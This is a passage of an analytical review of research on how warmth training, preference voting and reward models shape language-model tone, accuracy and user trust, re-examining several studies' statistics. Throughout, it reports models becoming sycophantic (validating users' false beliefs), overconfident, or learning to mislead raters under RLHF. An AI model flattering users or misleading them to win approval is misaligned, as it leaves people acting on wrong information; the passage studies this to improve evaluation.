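These averages are hard to square with the paper's abstract, which says that error rates rose by 10 to 30 points. The 2025 preprint of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), gives separate results for each model and kind of question. The table below shows how many points of accuracy each model lost, averaged over the four tests:

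| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |

Counting every kind of personal remark, the study has 90 combinations of model and question type. The loss reaches 10 points in only about a third of them, and most of those involve Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. The abstract's range seems to describe the worse combinations, with Qwen-32B's 27.5 points near the top. In the Oxford Internet Institute's announcement, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) write "up to 30% less accurate", which makes clear that 30 is a maximum.

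Sadness made the gap much larger for the two Llama models and Qwen-32B, but smaller for GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. The average of 11.9 points is therefore a poor guide to how a user's sadness would affect any particular model.

The regression's p-values are very small because it uses about 440,000 answers, but those answers come from only five pairs of models, and the pairs differ widely. Treating the five models as a sample of all models gives an average loss of 6.8 points on plain questions, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 14. All five models did worse after warmth training, which is fairly convincing evidence that the training hurts performance, but these figures can't predict the loss for a sixth model.

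The 11-point figure needs a similar caution because it measures more than sycophancy. In the same regression, the warm models' error rate was 7.6 points higher even when the user stated no belief, so the false belief added about 3.4 points.

### Whether warmth is the cause

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to the style of the training text, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations.

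Scores on MMLU (broad knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics) stayed about the same after warmth training, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Warm and original models also refused harmful requests at similar rates on AdvBench. By contrast, *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training makes models less safe against adversarial prompts. Similar refusal rates on one benchmark may not be enough to show that a model's safeguards are intact.

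Reply length explains very little of the difference in errors. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and GPT-4o marked an answer correct if any part of it contained the right information, which could favour long answers. But each extra 100 characters was associated with only 0.32 points fewer errors, so the difference in length accounts for less than half a point. The estimate after adjusting for length was still 6.99 points.

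The most useful control was a "cold" version of the training data. According to the preprint by Ibrahim and colleagues, GPT-4o produced it by rewriting the warm replies to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The researchers then trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the cold replies, and the resulting models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Any facts lost in the warm rewriting would probably be missing from the cold data too, so bad facts in the training data are unlikely to explain the warm models' errors.

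The cold model doesn't fully isolate the effect of warmth, because its training changes the style in the opposite direction instead of leaving it alone. Suppose that training on old ChatGPT replies lowers a model's accuracy by 5 points, and that a direct style raises it by 5. The cold model's accuracy would then stay the same, and the researchers would blame warmth for a drop that any training on these conversations would have caused. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) raises this objection and calls for a neutral baseline, trained on the same conversations without any particular tone. The results for Llama-70B give the objection some empirical support, since its accuracy rose by 4 to 8 points after cold training.

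The kind of warmth also matters. The rewriting instructions asked for reassurance, encouragement and validation of the user's feelings, and a model trained to validate feelings may well validate claims too. The experiment did not test warmth that is affectionate but blunt.

Ibrahim and colleagues also used a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) to ask three of the original models to be warm, without training them. Accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than it did after training. In the preprint, Qwen-32B became less accurate in every condition, by up to 12 points. Llama-70B became more accurate in all nine conditions without a false belief, including a gain of 4.4 points on plain questions. With a false belief, its accuracy rose slightly in some conditions and fell by up to 3.7 points in others. Llama-70B's gains show that warmth doesn't have to reduce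 accuracy.

Rewarding a model for warmth might have different effects from training it to imitate warm replies. At the exact optimum of the penalised objective, a reward that depends only on warmth does not change the proportion of right and wrong answers among equally warm replies. Accuracy would then fall only if the starting model's warm replies to a question were already less accurate than its neutral ones. Imitation training has no such constraint. In practice, raters also reward things other than warmth, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that raters may implicitly favour warmth over correctness. They also suggest that models may learn to associate warmth with softened truths because warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation.

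### Attempts to keep both

Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists. They did not test either. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* starts from the premise that warmth suits some tasks and interferes with others. It assigns a tone to each subject, so that some training replies are warm and others direct, firm or professional. It also trains models by reinforcement learning with a reward for empathy, plus terms for length and overall quality. Finally, it introduces a test that places factual questions in sad, angry, happy or desperate messages.

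The easiest remedy is to tell the model to be accurate. *FIGS* (2026) tried this with eight current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in multi-turn conversations. It used 390 conversations to test for sycophancy and another 110 to test whether models validate users when validation is due. With an ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic but seldom withheld deserved validation. Seven of the eight withheld it in at most 5.5% of cases.

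A prompt to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in every model. But it also made models withhold validation more often, and across all 500 conversations this increase was significant for seven of the eight models. In a smaller test with four assistants, even an accuracy prompt that explicitly allowed warmth increased failures to validate in two.

A cold model can give accurate replies that don't help the user. Suppose a woman with a late visa application says she feels foolish and has decided to keep her money and wait for the next round. She is right about the money, and a reply that only lists the office's deadlines would be accurate but wouldn't help her. The tests by Ibrahim and colleagues would not have detected this failure, because they scored only whether the answers were correct.

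### Summaries that turn neutral

Preference training can also change a text's sentiment when nobody has asked for a particular tone. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using only sources with clearly positive or negative sentiment. They scored the summaries with a sentiment classifier and measured the variance of the scores across the dataset, which would be zero if every summary were equally neutral.

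They report that preference training reduced this variance by 30% to 40%. In a small human evaluation with 50 pairs of summaries and three annotators, average expressiveness fell from 3.4 to 2.1. Krasitskii and colleagues blame the KL penalty, which they say suppresses rare, emotional words and steers the model towards safe ones. Their results for different penalty strengths, however, are difficult to reconcile with this explanation:

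| Training | $\beta$ | ROUGE-L | Sentiment variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 35.8 | 0.210 |
| PPO | 0.05 | 36.2 | 0.184 |
| PPO | 0.10 | 36.8 | 0.121 |
| PPO | 0.20 | 37.1 | 0.073 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 36.1 | 0.168 |
| DPO | 0.2 | 36.4 | 0.152 |
| DPO | 0.5 | 36.7 | 0.141 |

A very strong KL penalty should keep the policy close to the starting model, which has a variance of 0.210 and scores 35.8 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary. In the table, both measures move further from these values as the penalty grows, with ROUGE-L rising to 37.1. DPO shows the same pattern, although its $\beta$ also ties the policy to the starting model.

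If the reward favoured neutral text, summaries should become less neutral as the penalty $\beta$ grew, which is the opposite of the reported trend. Suppose the starting model writes neutral and emotional summaries equally often, and the reward model scores neutral ones 0.2 higher. Optimal tuning would then produce 98% neutral summaries at $\beta = 0.05$, 88% at 0.10 and 73% at 0.20.

The trend is mathematically possible if the reward is higher for neutral summaries on average but highest for a few emotional ones. Light and heavy tuning can then have opposite effects, as with sycophancy. But in that case the reward would be causing the neutrality, and a penalty well above 0.20 would bring the variance back up. The researchers stopped at 0.20 for PPO and do not report how far each policy had moved from the starting model. A mistake in how the code applied $\beta$ could also produce this pattern,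 though nothing in the paper confirms that.

Another difficulty with the proposed mechanism is that the penalty can stop emotional words from becoming more common than they were at the start, but it doesn't make them rarer. The policy and the starting model are identical when training begins, so at first the penalty doesn't push the policy in any direction. Once the reward has moved the policy, the penalty pulls it back towards the starting model's probabilities. If the starting model used "heartbreaking" in one summary in fifty, the penalty alone would keep it at one in fifty.

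Krasitskii and colleagues support their explanation with an attribution analysis. They split the training gradient into parts from the reward, the KL penalty and PPO's clipping (a limit on the size of each update), and estimated each part's effect on emotional words. They conclude that the penalty accounts for about 82% of the suppression. But the paper's table gives negative shares of 58% for the reward, 82% for the penalty and 75% for clipping. These add up to 215%, so they can't be shares of one total. The positive and negative shares for each component add up to 100%, so the 82% appears to mean that most of the penalty's own effect on emotional words was negative. It doesn't measure the size of that effect relative to the reward's.

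*Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, does divide up a single total, and the penalty's share of it is 62%. It reports the same downward trend, with variances of 0.58, 0.51 and 0.44 for the same three values of $\beta$. It defines variance within a text instead of across the dataset. That could explain the different scale, but the paper's later tables give 0.121 for ordinary RLHF, which doesn't fit that explanation. The two papers share models, datasets and much of their method, so one is not an independent replication of the other.

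The best evidence for the researchers' explanation comes from an experiment in which they weakened the penalty for emotional words only. The variance rose from 0.121 to 0.158 when they reduced the penalty by 30%, and to 0.167 when they reduced it by 50%, as one would expect if the penalty were suppressing those words. However, halving the penalty for all words, from 0.10 to 0.05, raised the variance more, to 0.184. The result may therefore be another instance of the same unexplained relationship between $\beta$ and variance.

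Other claims in the August paper also conflict with its tables. It says that summaries in Finnish and Hungarian lose more sentiment than those in other languages, but their variances after training (0.163 and 0.175) are higher than the 0.121 for English. The paper doesn't give the starting variance for each language, so these figures can't show which languages lost more. The June paper includes variances for the source texts, and there the variance falls more for Finnish and Hungarian. Those texts were machine translations, and the researchers acknowledge that translation may have changed the sentiment.

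Preference-trained summaries may well be flatter, since the variance was below the starting model's in every run and the annotators also noticed a difference. The cause is unproven, but the reward model is an obvious candidate. People who vote on chatbot replies tend to like a positive tone, but they may want a different tone in a summary of a furious Reddit post. Researchers could test the reward model by writing pairs of summaries with the same facts, one neutral and one emotional, and checking which it scores higher. They could also train with a much larger $\beta$, which should return the variance to 0.210 if the penalty works as intended.

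## Statistical audits of votes, preference data and reward models

Preference training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model, so researchers should know what raters favour before training on their choices. They can find out by analysing existing votes or by identifying which features of a reply raise a reward model's score.

### Tone on a public leaderboard

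On the website Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site ranks the models with a Bradley-Terry model that gives each of them a single strength, $s$. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the style of the replies to the formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \cdots\big)$$

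Each $z$ is the difference between the two replies in one style feature, scaled to the size of the replies. For length, $z$ is the difference divided by the sum, so replies of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while replies of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The fitted $\gamma$ measures how strongly the feature is associated with votes, and $s$ then estimates strength with style held equal. The first version covered length, headers, bold text and lists, and length had the largest effect.

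In 2025, Arena added emoji counts and tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, labelled the chatbot's side of each conversation with one of five tones, from very positive to very negative. It was instructed to judge only the chatbot's manner and to ignore the user's messages and any good or bad news in the content. Unlike an ordinary sentiment classifier, it should therefore label the kind reply about the late visa application neutral or positive. It reserved "negative" for replies that sounded dismissive, critical or frustrated, and "very negative" for angry or sarcastic ones.

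With tone and emojis in the formula, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Arena also calculated how often replies with one tone beat replies with another:

| Tone of the reply | Wins against neutral | Wins against negative |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 64% | 78% |
| Very negative | 54% | 65% |

Neutral replies lost to every tone except negative, so even very negative replies beat them. Arena attributes the success of very negative replies to some users asking for them, with prompts such as "Roast me". Voters therefore don't always prefer the more positive reply, and an audit that scored tone on a straight line from negative to positive would miss this.

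If a reward model learned the 64% as a general preference, a model that gave very positive replies 10% of the time and neutral replies otherwise would give very positive replies 97% of the time after optimal tuning at $\beta = 0.1$.

### Other explanations for the 64%

The win rates are simple averages, so they also reflect differences between models. Arena observes that recent models seem more emotionally expressive than older ones. If recent models are also more capable, cheerful replies would win more often even if nobody cared about tone. The formula accounts for this by giving each model its own strength.

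It can't account for differences between one model's better and worse replies. For example, a refusal may sound flat or dismissive, but it loses the vote because it didn't help. Arena acknowledges that positive tone and answer quality may be correlated. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang make the same point about length, since a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and more accurate.

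To estimate roughly how strong this link would have to be, suppose voters ignore tone and pick the better reply 80% of the time. To win 64% of the votes against neutral replies, very positive replies would have to be better in 73% of those contests. That seems high, so tone probably does influence votes. But the influence could be much smaller than the 64% suggests. If very positive replies were better in 60% of contests, they would win 56% of the votes even if voters ignored tone.

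Arena also ran the formula without the formatting features, to separate tone from other aspects of style, and positive tone still had a strong effect. But if cheerful replies also contain more lists, the estimated effect of tone will include the effect of the lists when lists are left out, so the version that includes formatting better tests whether tone matters separately.

The voters are another complication. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) lists confounding by "user-specific factors" among the persistent problems of learning from preferences. On Chatbot Arena, the person who votes also wrote the prompt. People who enjoy cheerful chat may write prompts that draw cheerful replies, so votes on cheerful replies would come disproportionately from people who like them. A model trained on those votes might then use the same tone with someone asking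 about tax.

### An economist's estimate from the same votes

Economists estimate what people value in a car or a breakfast cereal from the products they choose. Caoui's preliminary draft *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (2025) applies this approach to Chatbot Arena votes from 2024 and 2025. Caoui models the value of a reply as depending on features of the text, such as tone, readability and formatting, and features of the language model, such as its scores on standard tests. The weights on these features vary by person and prompt.

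On average, voters preferred positive replies to neutral ones and strongly disliked negative ones. The preference for positive replies agrees with Arena's result. The dislike of negative replies is compatible with the success of very negative ones if requests for a roast are rare, because rare requests barely affect an average over all prompts. Preferences varied considerably between prompts. For instance, voters valued complex language in mathematics and coding but mostly disliked it in practical guidance.

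Voters also favoured models with high test scores, so they weren't choosing on style alone. But test scores measure a model's average ability, and a strong model can still give a bad reply. So even after controlling for test scores, positive replies may have been better answers.

Caoui then estimates that people got 38% to 54% more value from chatbots in July 2025 than in July 2024. How much of this gain comes from capability rather than style (tone, readability and formatting) depends on the task. Capability accounts for 71% of the gain in coding, while style accounts for 44% to 47% of the gain in practical guidance. This method counts anything that wins votes as a benefit. If a breezy "Go ahead, you'll be fine!" wins the vote of the woman with the late visa application, it adds to her estimated benefit, even though she later loses the money she spent on her tickets.

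### Regression on a reward model's scores

Auditors can score any text with a reward model, without waiting for votes. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined an open reward model with 435 million parameters from the OpenAssistant project. The model's training data included Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains 160,800 pairs of replies and records which reply a human chose in each pair. The researchers also had a version of the model from before it was trained on this dataset.

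They asked GPT-4 Turbo to label every reply for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were "target" features, which the training was supposed to reward. The other 17, including sentiment, eloquence and honesty, were "spoiler" features, which the model might learn to reward by accident. The researchers then fitted this formula to the scores:

$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_k b_k f_k(t) + \varepsilon$$

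Here $f_k(t)$ is the label of reply $t$ for feature $k$, and $b_k$ is the number of points that go with that feature. The term $\alpha_i$ is the same for both replies in pair $i$, so it absorbs everything they share, including the prompt. A pair therefore helps estimate $b_k$ only if its replies differ in feature $k$. If one reply is positive, the other is neutral and all their other labels match, the formula predicts a gap of $b_{\text{sentiment}}$.

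The appendix of the preprint, *SEAL* (2024), gives coefficients for 15 features. The table shows six of them, with the frequency of each feature in the data:

| Feature | In chosen replies | In rejected replies | Coefficient before | Coefficient after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 94% | 90% | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Helpful | 78% | 70% | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Eloquent | 32% | 27% | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Sentiment | 0.21 (average) | 0.13 (average) | 0.59 | 0.77 |
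| Honest | 96% | 94% | −0.26 | −0.17 |
| Coherent | 87% | 80% | 0.23 | −0.38 |

Sentiment appears to be coded as −1 for negative, 0 for neutral and 1 for positive. If so, a positive reply would score 0.77 points above an otherwise similar neutral one and 1.53 above a negative one. Under a Bradley-Terry model, these gaps correspond to win rates of 68% and 82%. Arena's figures were 64% and 78%, but the labels, people and replies were all different, so the similarity may be coincidental.

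Most of this preference for positive sentiment was there before the model was trained on the Helpful and Harmless data. The earlier version, trained on comparisons of web-based answers, summaries and synthetic instructions, already had a sentiment coefficient of 0.59. Filtering cheerful replies out of the later dataset would probably not have removed the preference.

Chosen replies were just 0.08 points more positive on average, so tone can have decided only a small share of the human choices in the dataset. Tone could still matter in training, because a policy can change its tone in every reply, and what it gains by doing so depends on the coefficient on tone, not on how often tone decided the original choices.

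### Why the coefficients need care

Raters chose honest and coherent replies slightly more often than other replies, so there is no obvious reason for a reward model trained on those choices to penalize either quality. Yet the coefficients for honesty and coherence are both negative after training, which, taken at face value, means that the model scores dishonest and incoherent replies higher.

A more likely explanation is that the formula holds helpfulness constant. Coherence benefits the user largely by making a reply more helpful, and the helpfulness coefficient already includes that benefit. The coherence coefficient therefore compares coherent and incoherent replies that GPT-4 Turbo judged equally helpful, and an incoherent reply that is just as helpful probably has some other merit. The same reasoning applies to honesty, so its coefficient of −0.17 is poor evidence that the reward model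 penalizes honesty. The sentiment coefficient has the same limitation. It compares replies that differ in tone but have the same labels for helpfulness, eloquence and everything else, so it doesn't measure the total effect of making a reply more positive.

The labels are another weakness. The researchers had two smaller models, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, relabel 1% of the data. The new labels largely matched GPT-4 Turbo's for harmlessness and coherence, but for sentiment and eloquence they were in some cases entirely uncorrelated with GPT-4 Turbo's. The coefficient of 0.77 has a standard error of only 0.006, but it depends on which replies GPT-4 Turbo labelled as positive, and another labeller might label them differently.

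### Where the reward model contradicts people

Before training on the dataset, the reward model disagreed with the human choice in 43% of pairs, giving the higher score to the rejected reply. After training, it disagreed in 26%. In 8% of pairs, the model switched from agreeing with the human to disagreeing. The paper's abstract ties the 26% figure to pairs on which GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with people, but the results section gives it as a share of all pairs.

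If 74% of raters preferred the same reply in every pair, a perfect reward model would still contradict 26% of individual choices, so the 26% disagreement is not an error rate. Some of the human choices also look doubtful. GPT-4 Turbo's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness showed no preference in 73% of pairs. Among the rest, it agreed with the human in 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with the human both before and after training, but in only 34% of those where the reward model had disagreed both times. Revel and colleagues conclude that the two models share a standard of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the raters'. Either the models or the raters could be right about a particular pair, since two language models may make the same mistake.

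The researchers then tested how easily small changes in wording could alter the reward model's choices. Mistral 7B rewrote a random 1% of the pairs, about 1,600. The researchers instructed it to change only vocabulary and grammar and to keep the meaning, intent and intensity of every sentence. A figure caption in the paper attributes the result to rewriting replies to "sound more positive", but the instructions did not include this, so any shift in tone was accidental.

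Agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. The reward model was significantly more likely to turn against the human choice when the rewrite had made the preferred reply less positive or the rejected reply more positive. Accidental changes in coherence and eloquence had no significant effect. According to the paper, the two shifts in tone multiplied the odds of such a switch by 1.13 and 1.12. (The text attributes the second figure to preferred replies that became more positive, but its notation shows that it belongs to rejected ones.)

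These effects may be larger than they look. The researchers describe their method as logistic regression, in which coefficients translate into multipliers on the odds. But with 1,600 pairs, the standard error of such a coefficient can't be smaller than about 0.1, and the published standard errors are about 0.07. Those fit an ordinary linear regression better, in which case the same coefficients would mean that the chance of a switch rose by 12 and 10 percentage points. By comparison, an odds multiplier of 1.13 would raise a 5% chance only to 5.6%.

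### Rewriting a text twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a single attribute affects a reward model's score. For sentiment, it has GPT-4o rewrite each reply with the opposite sentiment and change nothing else. Simply comparing the average scores of positive and negative replies might not isolate the effect of sentiment, because positive replies may also be longer, clearer or more helpful.

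However, GPT-4o does change other things when it rewrites a text. In one example, it shortened a film review and also removed stray HTML codes for line breaks. A reward model that penalizes such codes might score the shorter version higher, and comparing it with the original would make the whole gain look like an effect of brevity.

The researchers' solution is to have GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite. It lengthens the short review again, and the new long version has no codes either. Comparing the two rewrites then leaves only the effect of length. For sentiment, the estimate is the average of

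$$R(\text{positive rewrite}) - R(\text{negative rewrite})$$

A negative review becomes positive in the first rewrite and negative again in the second, and the reverse happens to a positive one. GPT-4o writes both texts in every comparison, so its habits of spelling, formatting and phrasing appear on both sides and cancel out on average.

The cancellation assumes that the accidental changes follow the same pattern in both rewrites and that their effect on the score does not depend on the reply's sentiment. Under these assumptions, Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true effect as the number of texts grows. They also tested the method on about 9,000 film reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of the reward model. Length should have almost no effect on such a classifier's score. They selected reviews so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. The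 naive method then found a large effect of length, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60.

### Ten rewritten replies

Reber and colleagues found that, across several attributes and datasets, estimates based on two rewrites differed substantially from those of the naive method. They present these estimates in charts and also print sentiment scores for ten randomly selected replies from the Helpful and Harmless data. ArmoRM, an open reward model, gave the ten original replies scores from 0.048 to 0.109.

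| Method | Advantage of positive replies |
|---|---|
| Naive comparison of originals | 0.014 |
| Original against one rewrite | 0.016 |
| Two rewrites against each other | 0.020 |

Ten replies are too few to determine the size of the effect, but they show how the method works. In one, the chatbot asks what the user means by "task rabbit" and scores 0.077. When GPT-4o was instructed to make this reply positive, it also answered the question, beginning with "Certainly!", and the score rose to 0.108. The second rewrite was negative in tone but still answered the question, and it scored 0.094. Comparing the original with only the first rewrite would attribute 0.031 points to positive tone, although more than half of that increase came from answering the question. Comparing the two rewrites gives an estimate of 0.014 points for tone.

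In other examples, the rewrite changes what the reply claims as well as how it sounds, and a second rewrite doesn't solve this problem. One reply lists potatoes, tomatoes and other vegetables as "popular choices", and the negative version calls them unpopular. Another describes what a degree in criminal justice prepares students for, and the negative version says what the degree can't do. The degree example accounts for about a third of the total effect across the ten replies. ArmoRM may have scored the negative version lower because it was unhelpful or wrong, whatever its tone. The rewriter also didn't have the user's prompt, so it couldn't check whether the new version still answered the question.

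The method also compares positive replies with negative ones, whereas most chatbot replies are closer to neutral. Six of the ten originals were labeled "negative", but some of them were clearly neutral, such as a suggestion to try meditation or breathing exercises. For five of the six, the positive rewrite scored within 0.002 of the original. Negative rewrites sometimes changed the score far more. When a "wonderful" example of a seafood soup became a "disappointing" one, the score fell from 0.102 to 0.051. On this small sample, ArmoRM seems to lower scores for negative sentiment more than it raises them for positive sentiment, so using it as the reward in training might remove complaints without making ordinary replies more cheerful.

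Such audits can also reveal side effects of attempts to fix a reward model. One developer had modified a reward model to reduce its preference for long answers. Reber and colleagues found that the original model's preference for length was probably weaker than naive estimates suggested, and that the modified model no longer favoured length but now penalised complexity.

### What each method can establish

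Regression can find associations in people's votes, such as positive replies winning more often than neutral ones from equally strong models. These associations roughly predict what a reward model would learn from those votes. They don't show that making a given reply more positive would have won it more votes, unless the regression includes everything else that affects both tone and quality.

Rewriting a reply can show that changing its tone changes its score, provided that the content stays the same. This is closer to what developers need to know, because a policy in training also changes its replies and is rewarded according to their new scores. Rewriting could also help answer the open question of what flattened the summaries in the experiments by Krasitskii and colleagues. But the result applies to only one reward model. To learn whether people have the same preferences, researchers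 would have to ask them to vote on the rewritten pairs, shown in random order. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang announced plans for randomised trials of length and formatting on Chatbot Arena.

Neither method can show whether a preference is a mistake. That requires knowing which replies were right.

### Confidence and hedging

This limit matters most for trustworthiness. Caoui found that voters strongly dislike tentative replies. Replies from OpenAI's and Google's models also became more assertive over time, while those from Anthropic's models stayed about as assertive as before. The trend is consistent with training on preferences like these, but its cause can't be determined from the votes.

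A dislike of hedging looks like the bias that makes models overconfident, but it need not be one. Consider two invented reward models that score the same answers in a confident and a hedged version:

| Answer | Reward model 1, confident | Reward model 1, hedged | Reward model 2, confident | Reward model 2, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first model adds a point for confidence whether or not the answer is right, so a policy trained on it would learn to sound certain about everything. The second rewards confidence only when the answer is right, which is the behavior LACIE's training pairs were meant to encourage.

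A regression with a single coefficient for confidence can easily fail to distinguish the two models. If 80% of the answers are right, confidence adds an average of 1 point to the first model's scores and 0.6 to the second's, so the second model also looks biased towards confidence, though slightly less. Auditors can tell the models apart only by looking at right and wrong answers separately.

Double rewriting suits this test because its assumptions allow the effect of confidence to depend on whether the answer is right. Auditors could take answers of known correctness, have a language model write a confident and a hedged version of each, and calculate the effect separately for right and wrong answers. A positive effect for wrong answers would be clear evidence of a harmful bias. The rewriter would have to keep the answer the same. For example, it could change "the office will certainly accept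 it" to "the office will probably accept it", but not to "the office may refuse it".

Votes need the same separation. If most of a good model's replies are right, voters can reasonably prefer a direct answer to one with many caveats. A general dislike of tentative replies is consistent with the rater's behaviour in the visa example, but it doesn't show how often people choose a confident answer that is wrong.

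### When liking a tone is not an error

*SEAL* defines sentiment in advance as an unintended feature that shouldn't affect the reward model's scores, then uses regression to measure how much the model rewards a positive tone. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang concede that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. If a user asks for a roast, a calm, factual list of her faults is a worse answer than an actual roast, but a rating that removed the effect of tone would treat the two as equally good.

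A preference for tone seems legitimate when the voter would keep it after learning everything relevant about the content. The woman with the visa application might prefer a kind refusal to a curt one with the same advice. This is a matter of taste that does her no harm, and she is the best judge of which reply she likes. If she prefers "Go ahead, you'll be fine!" to the kind refusal, she has probably been misled, partly by its tone, and would take back her vote once the office rejected her application.

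Some people might knowingly accept a less accurate answer if it is more pleasant. In casual conversation that is their choice to make, but it is harder to accept in practical guidance, where the harm often comes later and may affect other people, such as a patient whose carer asked about a dose.

Training can amplify even a legitimate taste into a bad result. In Arena's comparison of very positive and neutral replies, 36% of the wins went to the neutral reply. If the two replies were equally good, none of those voters made a mistake. A model tuned on the pooled votes could still become very positive in nearly every reply, which would suit the majority but rarely give the rest the tone they prefer. Fitting tone to the person or the prompt would help, and Caoui's finding that tastes vary between prompts suggests that there are differences a model could fit.

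Current leaderboards would need another step to separate voters' taste from their errors. For questions with known answers, a site could tell voters whether each reply was correct and let them vote again. If voters still chose the warmer of two correct replies, their choice would reflect taste. The share of voters who switched away from a wrong reply would show how often its manner had misled people.

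## Studies of what makes people trust an answer

Several research groups have used questions with known answers to study what people believe and why. Their results depend a good deal on how they measured trust.

### Four ways to measure trust

Researchers could ask the woman with the late visa application to rate how trustworthy the chatbot seemed, to pick the more trustworthy of two chatbots, or to say whether she thinks the answer is correct. They could also see whether she buys the tickets.

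Questionnaires are the easiest of these to run. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which measures "performance trust" with four items (dependable, capable, consistent, meticulous) and "moral trust" with six (moral, truthful, considerate, genuine, having integrity, having goodwill). Consideration and goodwill overlap with warmth, so a warmer model should score higher on moral trust. Users can't know enough to judge some of the other items, such as whether a chatbot is consistent, after one conversation.

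Asking people which of two models they trust more avoids the problem that some people give higher ratings than others. But their answers don't show whether they trust either model enough to rely on it.

Asking people to accept or reject an answer comes closer to measuring reliance. If researchers know the right answer, they can count how often people accept a wrong one, as Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did in their human evaluation of LACIE. However, participants usually risk nothing by accepting an answer, and a yes or no doesn't show how sure they are.

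The most direct evidence that people rely on advice is that they follow it when they would lose something if it were wrong. Researchers can create a mild version of this risk by paying people more for correct judgements, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Even then, people may follow advice they don't trust much. Someone who thinks a chatbot's answer has a 40% chance of being right should still choose it from four options if each of the others seems less likely.

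### Ties on trust

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a project that recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 models. Participants chose their own topic and sent each message to two anonymous models at once. After at least three exchanges, they compared the models on four qualities and named an overall winner. They could declare a tie on any quality or overall.

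| Judgement | Share of ties |
|---|---|
| Overall winner | 10% |
| Communication style | 17% to 20%, depending on age group |
| Task performance and reasoning | 32% to 39%, depending on age group |
| Trust, ethics and safety | 65% |

Most people could say which model had the better manner, but most could not say which deserved more trust. The 65% and 10% figures imply that at least 55% of comparisons had a clear overall winner but a tie on trust. Voters did not choose those winners because they had noticed a difference in trustworthiness.

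Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become similarly safe, or that ordinary conversations seldom give people a reason to judge these qualities. The category also combines reliability, transparency, ethics and safety, so someone who found one model more reliable and the other more careful might reasonably call it a tie. But 71.5% of the conversations were requests for information, where reliability surely matters. Many participants may have been unable to check what they read.

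To handle ties, the researchers extended the Bradley-Terry model. If $\eta$ is one model's advantage over the other and $\nu$ the general tendency to call a tie on a given quality, then

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}+\nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}+\nu}$$

For two equally good models, a 10% tie rate corresponds to $\nu \approx 0.22$ and a 65% tie rate to $\nu \approx 3.7$. If model A instead has an advantage of $\eta = 0.5$, it wins 67% of comparisons and loses 24% at the lower $\nu$, but wins 28% and loses 10% at the higher $\nu$. The rest are ties.

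The study used these votes to rank models, not to train them. If developers trained a model on votes with this many ties, they would need about 2.6 times as many comparisons to get the same number of clear choices. They would also have to decide how to handle the ties, because the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss doesn't account for them.

Suppose 35% of raters see a difference in trustworthiness between two replies, and those raters prefer the sounder reply by 60 to 40. If the developers discard the other 65% of judgments as ties, the reward gap is $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$, and optimal tuning at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of the sounder reply by 58. This treats the opinion of a minority as if every rater shared it. If the developers instead count each tie as half a win for each reply, the factor falls to about 4.

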